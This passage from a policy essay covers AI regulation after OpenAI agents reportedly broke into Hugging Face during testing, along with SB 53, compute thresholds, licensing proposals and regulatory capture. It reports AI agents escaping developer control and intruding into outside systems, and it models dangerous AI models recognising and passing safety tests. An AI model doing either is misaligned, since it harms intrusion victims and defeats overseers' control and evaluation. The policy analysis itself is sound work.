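The complaint mentions fear of catastrophe, but the case doesn't depend on it. To show why the matter is urgent, the state quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. To win, it has to prove what OpenAI said, what OpenAI did and who was put at risk. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it is a weak defence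 to a claim about misleading statements.

The older law may also cost OpenAI more than SB 53 could. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each one counted as a single violation, the total would be only

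80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh. ChatGPT has far more users than pelvic mesh had buyers, so the same method could produce many more violations.

OpenAI has said that SB 53 is too narrow. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It had lobbied against the original bill a year earlier. The monitoring duty it proposed would have applied to the July tests, and an inspector could check compliance from the company's logs.

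### Challenges from Washington and from xAI

The federal government has tried to discourage state laws of this kind. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes. A Justice Department task force now targets California's AI laws, among others, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). But an executive order can't override a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a statute, or a court would have to find that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. When members of Congress tried to put pre-emption into a defence bill in late 2025, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, and the provision did not pass. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

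A constitutional challenge might be more dangerous. Courts defer to legislatures on economic matters but examine more closely laws that force people to speak, such as a duty to publish a safety framework. xAI has already sued over a different California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data. Sokhansanj points out that xAI's arguments about forced speech and trade secrets could be used against other transparency laws. The duties to follow a plan and to report incidents privately to officials would probably be easier to defend than the duty to publish.

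### SB 1047 and models nobody had seen

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to test for dangerous capabilities, be able to shut a model down promptly and pay for an annual outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

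Critics objected that the bill regulated models not yet known to exist, and no company had in fact publicly confirmed training a model that large. Eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill, an unusual intervention in state legislation, and criticised, among other things, its focus on hypothetical dangers. Newsom objected to the size test itself, warning that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous.

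The complaint about nonexistent models is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that applies only above a certain size burdens nobody until somebody builds a model that large. Outside researchers estimated that xAI did so within months of the veto. The complaint is stronger against the ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk". To enforce that ban, a judge would have had to decide how likely an unprecedented model was to cause a disaster, and the evidence for such a judgment was very limited in 2024. It is still fairly limited for loss of control, though considerably better for hacking.

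After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that SB 53 tries to put those recommendations into law. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's release ban, shutdown requirement and audits.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, argues that Newsom should have signed the first, SB 1047. The July break-in supports his argument on reporting. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report incidents in which a model acted autonomously in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. The bill's shutdown requirement would have helped less, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but took eight days to notice that it needed to.

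### How a compute threshold misses its target

All these laws select models partly by a *compute threshold*, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. Such a threshold appeals to lawmakers because a company can calculate its figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But compute is only an input, and developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same amount.

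*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) showed how far training compute had diverged from capability. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 had complained that no model was large enough to reach the bill's 10²⁶ threshold, but two years later some of the world's most capable models were below it.

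Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it must publish a framework. But the framework and the reports on new releases and incidents have to cover only *frontier models*, the ones above the threshold. So if a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations evaded Anthropic's control and injured someone, SB 53 would not require a report. The EU's threshold is lower, so its rules would cover the same model if Anthropic had put it on the European market.

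A lower number only buys time. Suppose that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, an invented rate. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would then need

10²⁶ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year

10²⁶ / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years

Soon after that, it would also fall below the European threshold. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total computation, but it doesn't clearly count the computation used for a larger model when a smaller one has learned to copy its answers.

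The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. A threshold based on measured ability would track the danger more closely, but it would rely on tests that models may recognise as tests. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested selecting companies instead, for instance by how much they spend on AI research, and applying the duties to everything they build. Kaplan's statement strengthens their case. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total computing power may be a better guide to what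 it can build than the cost of any one model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). In December, the White House gave six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

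The accord asks companies to submit to outside audits, which SB 53 does not require of any company. But a company that misses the accord's deadline breaks no law, and a regulator could sue only if the company also lied about it. If the company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, and California could treat it as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. A company that openly abandoned the accord would face neither claim. The accord could still matter later if a legislature copied its terms into a statute, or if a court came to see outside audits as part of ordinary care.

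### Whether to act before there is proof

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about acting on unproven dangers, usually starting from the *precautionary principle*. The principle has a weak and a strong version. Under a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong version, anyone who wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe. The weak version is enough to justify SB 53, while a rule requiring permission before release would draw on the strong one.

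The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precautions carry risks of their own, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids the precaution along with the activity. For example, Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led to more than a thousand deaths in cold weather because people heated their homes less. Defenders of precaution can point to asbestos. A British factory inspector reported the harm done by its dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last form of it until 1999.

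Sunstein's criticism applies more strongly to a halt on AI development than to SB 53, because a safety plan or an incident report seems unlikely to kill anyone. They do cost money and take staff time, and they might give false reassurance.

In AI policy, the same argument has been about how much evidence regulation needs. From 2024, a group of prominent academics that included Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Dawn Song called for AI policy based on scientific evidence about real risks. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They supported using evidence but warned that requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation would lead to endless delay, as it had when tobacco companies called for more research. They also argued that the available evidence is skewed, because companies hold much of it and choose what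 to release, researchers study what is easy to measure, and new kinds of harm have no record. They proposed that governments first pass rules that produce evidence, such as registration, incident reports, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They argued that such rules about process need much less proof than rules about what a company may build.

The two sides were closer than their titles suggested. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in *Science* in July 2025 that policy should also help generate evidence, and recommended more transparency about safety practices and protection for outside researchers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as meant to produce information for later decisions. This is intended to ease a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait.

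The exchange doesn't settle how to treat expensive measures while the evidence comes in. But the events of 2026 support Casper and colleagues' position on disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control while publicly disclosing 27. The state learned the larger number by investigating the company, four months after the break-in, and not from any report that SB 53 required. A law meant to generate evidence will generate little if companies have to report only after somebody has been hurt.

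### Whether such laws enforce only paperwork

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that these laws require companies to write documents, which don't keep an AI system under control. Moses observes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A developer could publish an undemanding framework, follow it fully and still lawfully release a dangerous model.

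SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The attorney general can catch a company breaking a specific promise, such as "we will monitor every hacking test and stop it within an hour of an escape", but a promise to "take appropriate steps" is nearly impossible to break. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these documents among the choices that will shape how the law works, and it may be the most important one.

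Detecting violations is another weak point of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), so fewer of the insiders the state depends on can safely report violations.

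The law does more than require paperwork, however. The duty to follow a plan, which is at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, governs conduct, as does the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally, the kind of use in which the July incident began. Disclosure sometimes changes behaviour on its own, too. In 1986, Congress required American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, but not to reduce them. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, although researchers dispute how much of the fall was real and how much was due to accounting changes.

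One suggestive example comes from AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August 2026, OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. The written threshold played at least some part in that pause. SB 53's role is less clear, because OpenAI adopted its framework in 2023, before the law existed, and had just suffered a very public embarrassment. Under the law, however, a company that ignored such a threshold now would risk a lawsuit as well as criticism.

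California may soon add duties that are harder to meet with paperwork alone. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, what to do about mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. An inspector could enforce a duty to admit an auditor as easily as a duty to publish a plan, and the auditor could see whether anyone was watching the tests.

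## Why an untested risk leads to proposals for licensing

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all allow a developer to release a frontier model without asking permission. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to wait for an authority's approval. This difference decides the outcome when nobody can tell whether a model is safe, because licensing moves the burden of proof from the enforcer to the developer. An enforcer who can't prove that a model is likely to do harm loses the case and the developer carries on, whereas a licence applicant who can't prove that a model is safe has to stop. Anyone who fears an untestable risk therefore has a reason to prefer licensing.

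### One model and one regulator

Suppose a regulator and a developer agree that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would escape control and cause a catastrophe (the figures in this example are invented). If the regulator has to persuade a court that the danger is more likely than not, 10 percent is too low, and the developer can release the model. If a licensing law instead requires the developer to show that the chance is below 0.1 percent, the developer can't release the same model on the same evidence.

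Whoever has the burden of proof would lose at any estimate between 0.1 and 50 percent. The survey medians all fall in that range, from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the AI safety leaders' 25 percent, although they estimate the risk from AI as a whole rather than from a single model.

Good tests can move an estimate out of the range. In odds, 10 percent is 1 to 9 and 0.1 percent is 1 to 999, so the developer needs results that are 999/9 = 111 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. With the same pass rates as in the earlier example of test recognition, 95 percent for a safe model and 30 percent for a dangerous one, each pass counts for about 3.2, and five independent passes are enough:

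(0.95 / 0.30)⁵ ≈ 318

If a dangerous model usually detects the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a safe model is only 1.06 times as likely to pass, and the developer needs 88 passes in a row. Even a safe model would have only about a 1 percent chance of achieving this, so a statute that worked as a licensing scheme with the first test would in effect be a ban with this one. Repeated passes on real tests would probably be even weaker evidence of safety, because a model that detects one test is likely to detect similar ones.

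Better tests would also help the enforcer. One failure on the first test would raise the regulator's estimate from 10 percent to about 61 percent, which is enough for a civil court. It would take four failures on the second test to meet the civil court's standard.

The critics are right that when a risk is hard to test, people tend to call for requiring permission in advance. But the same difficulty undermines licensing, because an authority without a good test can only refuse everyone or decide on some other basis.

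### The model of drug approval

The US Congress moved the burden of proof onto drug manufacturers in two stages. In 1937, a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that they contained alcohol. A year later, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold.

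*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses *approval regulation* to mean a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A drug company, for example, tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy people for basic toxicity, then on patients, and submits a huge file to the regulator. Because the regulator can refuse approval, the company has a reason to test more than it otherwise would. New drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company has to stay on good terms with the regulator.

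This system suits drugs better than frontier AI. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but anyone with the right access can change a model's abilities by training it further or giving it new tools. Doctors also know how to look for liver damage and have long records of how often drugs cause it. AI testers have no comparable list of likely harms, and they tend to test for what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

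An AI model can also be dangerous before its release. A failed drug poses little danger on a shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Approval just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs and data centres.

Drug regulation isn't always thorough either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. They also point out that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. They stress that none of this makes approval regulation impossible for AI. Since they wrote, testers have become much better at measuring whether a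 model can hack, but not at measuring whether it would try to take control.

Supporters of licensing often mention aircraft as well, since governments certify a new model before anyone has died in one. The standard for a large airliner is that a catastrophic failure of a system should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers don't fly a new model for that long first, so engineers measure how often parts fail and calculate how those failures combine. A state can therefore demand proof of safety against a disaster that has never happened to a particular machine, but only if somebody has a tested theory of how the machine fails, which AI developers don't yet have.

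### Proposals since 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, 2024). The agency could also revoke licences. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. At the same hearing, Marcus asked for an FDA-like system that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Marcus doubts that AI will kill everyone, so a person can want licensing without accepting the extinction argument. But two years later, Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

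In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to make developers comply, including licences for only the riskiest activities.

The campaign group ControlAI goes further in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which proposes separate licences for training a model, running a large data centre and building applications on a licensed model. The first applies at 10²⁵ operations and the second to data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre at that limit would need

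10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds

or a little over three years, to train a model that needed the first licence. Ten such centres working together could do it in under four months, so the regulator would also have to notice when unlicensed centres cooperated.

| Proposal | What triggers the requirement | What the developer must show | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Capabilities above a certain scale | Compliance with safety standards | A new federal agency | Senate testimony |
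| *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | Developing or deploying the most capable models | Risk assessments, outside scrutiny and compliance with standards | A government regulator | Policy paper |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ operations for training; separate triggers for data centres and applications | Plans to reduce risks and shut systems down; data centres must track hardware and know their customers | A national regulator, with a board that sets thresholds | Campaign proposal |
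| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Participation in government testing and disclosure of technical information | Department of Energy | Bill, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | 10²⁵ operations, once a pause has ended | A plan before development, then a model fit for release | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Bill, not passed |

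The fourth proposal, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), is not quite a licence, because developers would have to take part in the government's testing programme but would not have to pass before deploying a model. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a similar framework, in which a federal centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. American drug law had the same weakness between 1938 and 1962, when a drug was in effect approved if the FDA ran out of time.

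None of the five proposals is law anywhere. China probably has the closest existing rules. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the public, and in practice the authorities can hold a product back. Their tests focus on forbidden content, especially political content. China's system shows that a government can license models on testable conditions, but also that those conditions may be unrelated to catastrophic risk.

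### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching American proposal. Casar said cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The two justified the proposal mainly by recent events. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, cites break-ins by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all three companies' earlier promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind.

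The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had enough staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, a company would need a licence, called a charter, to build or sell such systems. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means losing its legal right to exist.

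Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include a system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that the best current models already do. The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Since the sponsors had said that current models can automate such research, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories already make.

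That reading seems right. Because the sponsors wrote precursors into law, a prosecutor would have to prove only that a system had a listed trait, which a laboratory can test, and could leave extinction out of the case. But the list covers a very wide range of systems, because another listed trait is the capacity to deceive humans, which almost any chatbot has if someone asks it to play a liar. This part of the bill also leaves the burden of proof on the state, as in any criminal case. Only the charter and the final approval would move it to the developer.

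Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse it and called for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, the Alliance joined the lawsuit asking a court to freeze frontier development. In November, Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans. The new bill would need to define that term, since Reason found that the original September bill uses it once without defining it.

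### Whether a government could enforce a licence

The main practical objection to licensing is that a malicious developer can ignore the law, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in 2023. To catch one, a government would have to monitor data centres, and as training gets cheaper, it would need other countries' help to monitor more and more of them. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. Licensing could therefore gain "a few years of time" at most.

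Later events have strengthened this objection for any fixed level of ability. Altman put the cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023, at more than $100 million. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, a model that matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many tests, had cost about $5.6 million. That leaves out earlier experiments, but the amount of computation is informative too. A standard approximation multiplies six by the number of parameters in use and by the number of word fragments in the training data:

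6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the threshold in ControlAI's proposal and the Sanders bill, so DeepSeek would not have needed a training licence under either.

Only a few companies can afford to train the newest models, and Carpenter and Ezell observed in 2024 that the cost was rising quickly. A regulator could identify those companies without searching every server room. How long that helps depends on how fast the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. Suppose a dangerous level first costs $1 billion to reach. At two hypothetical rates, the cost would fall to $1 million in about six years if it dropped by two-thirds each year, and in about four if it dropped by five-sixths. Narayanan and Kapoor's "few years" therefore looks about right, but someone who fears extinction might value those years highly if researchers could use them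 to make AI controllable.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, makes a related objection in a piece published by Brookings. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and Wheeler found them an imprecise way to regulate. Over time, broadcasters persuaded the government to weaken or drop the public duties attached to their licences, and the licences came to protect the broadcasters' business instead. Unlicensed stations also kept appearing, including one in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of an ordinary laptop and a transmitter. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" to spread in the same way, since anyone can download and modify an open model.

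Wheeler still thinks Altman was right about two of the three parts of his proposal, binding standards and an expert agency to enforce them. Wheeler wants the standards to apply to everyone and to address AI's effects. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference even though its maker needed no broadcasting licence. This approach works well for fraud or discrimination but less well for a catastrophe, because the agency would have to act before it could observe the effect.

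Critics often argue both that licensing is impossible to enforce and that it would stifle competition. These claims seem to conflict, but both could be true, because small companies that obey the law might give up while criminals and foreign governments carried on. How much damage that would do depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from the few companies able to build the most capable systems, a law that binds only those companies deals with most of it, but such a law would not stop a terrorist with a copied model.

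### Openness and concentrated power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that licensing could make a powerful technology more dangerous. As with a computer or a pen, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm. A regulator who insisted on safety would therefore let the public use the model only through a restricted service, while a few companies kept the full version. If AI became powerful enough to threaten humanity, those companies could become stronger than any government, and the licensing board itself might become the most powerful group in the world. Everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the model, bribe the people guarding it or train another.

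Howard also doubts that limits on computation can work, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet to train a model. Later, in 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect linked machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters. By the approximation above, this took less than a hundredth of the computation that would trigger ControlAI's training licence.

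Howard would rather open the models to everyone and rely on the fact that most people want to protect each other. That is a good answer to some kinds of misuse, since many defenders can look for the same software flaw. It is a weaker answer to loss of control, where one developer's mistake might be enough. If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *q* of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is

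1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If *q* is 1 percent, an invented figure, the total risk is about 5 percent with five developers and 63 percent with a hundred. Openness might lower *q*, because more researchers would find problems early. But to keep the total at 5 percent with a hundred developers, it would have to cut *q* to about a twentieth. Howard gives reasons to expect some improvement, but no evidence of one that large.

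Later events have also weakened the essay's case for regulating the use of models instead of their development. Howard argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models did their damage while the company was still testing them. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then a law on use would have to apply inside the laboratory before release, which is much of what supporters of licensing want.

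### Licensing and its alternatives

A licence can set conditions that an inspector can check today. The applicant might have to secure the model against theft, limit its ability to help with weapons, and show in repeated trials that it can stop an escaped agent within an hour. A company could meet these conditions, so the licence would not be a disguised ban. It would not certify that the model poses no risk of extinction, so supporters would have to defend it as a way to reduce known dangers that might lead to worse ones.

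They could defend it against ordinary liability by pointing out that compensation is useless if no one is left to pay or be paid. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that liability deters too little when an injurer can't pay for the whole harm. Suppose that a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage:

Expected damage: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

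Expected payment: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

The company bears a twentieth of the expected cost, and it would bear none of the cost of extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts partly remedy this by adding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. OpenAI might then have had to pay more for what happened in July. But the proposal would do nothing about a system that caused no harm before a catastrophe.

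Compensation fails as a remedy, which is a good reason to act beforehand, but a licence is only one way to do that. A legislature can also require disclosure, as California has, or send in auditors who report problems but have no veto. It can slow everyone down by halting the construction of data centres, as one bill would. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cites warnings from Musk and Amodei in support. The White House has left room for self-regulation. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up its own standards body. The task force behind that plan has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). These measures can also be combined, as they are for drug companies, which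 need the FDA's approval and still face lawsuits from injured patients.

Defenders of the extinction argument should want different measures depending on how strong a version of it they hold. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no applicant should get a licence to build superintelligence by current methods, so the consistent demand is a ban. Someone who puts the risk at a fraction of a percent may find disclosure and audits enough. Licensing suits someone between these positions who believes that some powerful models are safe, that tests can identify them well enough, and that the authorities can find developers who don't apply. None of these three claims follows from the extinction argument. People can examine the last two, which concern testing and policing, without deciding whether AI will end humanity.

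## Whether licensing would favour established AI companies

Licensing could be justified on safety grounds and still protect the companies that already lead the market. Critics often go further and treat those companies' interest in licensing as proof that the danger is invented. This accusation combines three claims:

1. Licensing would help incumbents.
2. Incumbents promote extinction warnings for that reason.
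3. The warnings are therefore false.

Economists can test the first claim by comparing firms before and after a regulation. The second claim is about motive, so the evidence has to come from private documents, lobbying records and what companies do when a rule would hurt them. Only evidence about AI can support the third claim.

The third claim doesn't follow from the second, as the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) illustrates. DuPont, the largest producer of these refrigerants, resisted limits on them for years, then backed an international agreement in 1986. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes. Even if that was its motive, CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and governments didn't have to rely on DuPont's word because scientists had measured the loss over Antarctica.

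A financial motive is a reason to trust a company's warning less, but it doesn't weaken evidence that outsiders gathered, such as Hugging Face's discovery of the July intrusion. Warnings about extinction have no equivalent of the Antarctic measurements to support them, so motive matters more in judging them than it did with CFCs.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

A regulation favours large companies when much of its cost stays the same whatever the company's size. Suppose that getting a licence takes $5 million in tests, lawyers and staff time. As a share of annual revenue, that is

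$5 million / $500 million = 1% for a large company

$5 million / $10 million = 50% for a small one

The small company would probably leave the market or sell itself to a larger one. But if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over its large competitor.

Some of the most detailed published estimates of compliance costs are for the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The higher setup cost is 16.5 percent of annual revenue for a firm with €2 million in revenue, and 0.07 percent for one with €500 million. A firm that already has such a system would pay much less.

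Compliance is a much smaller part of the cost of entering the frontier model market. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $5 million licence adds 0.5 percent. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues quote an economist at an American think tank who said the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. The economist is probably right about the fee, but a licence can keep competitors out in other ways.

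### Delay, standards and open models

Waiting for a licence usually hurts a start-up more than an incumbent. A start-up with $30 million that spends $2.5 million a month would use up half its money during a six-month wait, while an incumbent could keep selling its current model. But if smaller or foreign developers need no licence, they can use those six months to catch up with the incumbent.

Companies can also influence the standard that applicants have to meet. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private fire-safety code that many states and cities adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and vote at its annual meeting, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury later found against the main defendant, though it accepted that the company had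 acted partly because it believed plastic was unsafe. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to adopt the same practices. If a regulator adopted a leading AI laboratory's own safety tests as the official ones, that laboratory would already know how to pass them.

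Limits on open models could matter more than delay or standards. A licence might require the developer to be able to shut down every copy of a model. A developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, couldn't meet this condition, because anyone may have a copy. The condition would in effect ban open release. Small companies that build products on free models would have to rent models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Exempting small companies from licensing wouldn't help them, because they use these models and don't train them.

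### Evidence from drugs and data protection

American drug regulation is probably the closest precedent. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA rules greatly reduced smaller companies' research productivity but affected larger companies much less. The larger companies gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in research. This is good evidence for the first claim, though it doesn't show that the public lost overall, because the FDA also kept dangerous drugs off the market.

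Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, had a similar effect without any licensing. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that provided them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

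These laws mostly applied to small firms as well as large ones. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic studied American regulation more generally, using the share of wages that employers spent on compliance work between 2002 and 2014. The share averaged 1.34 percent and was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees, not at the smallest ones. Exemptions for small firms may partly explain this. If so, a licensing law with an exemption might do the most damage to medium-sized developers that have just outgrown it, which are the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

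### Research on regulatory capture

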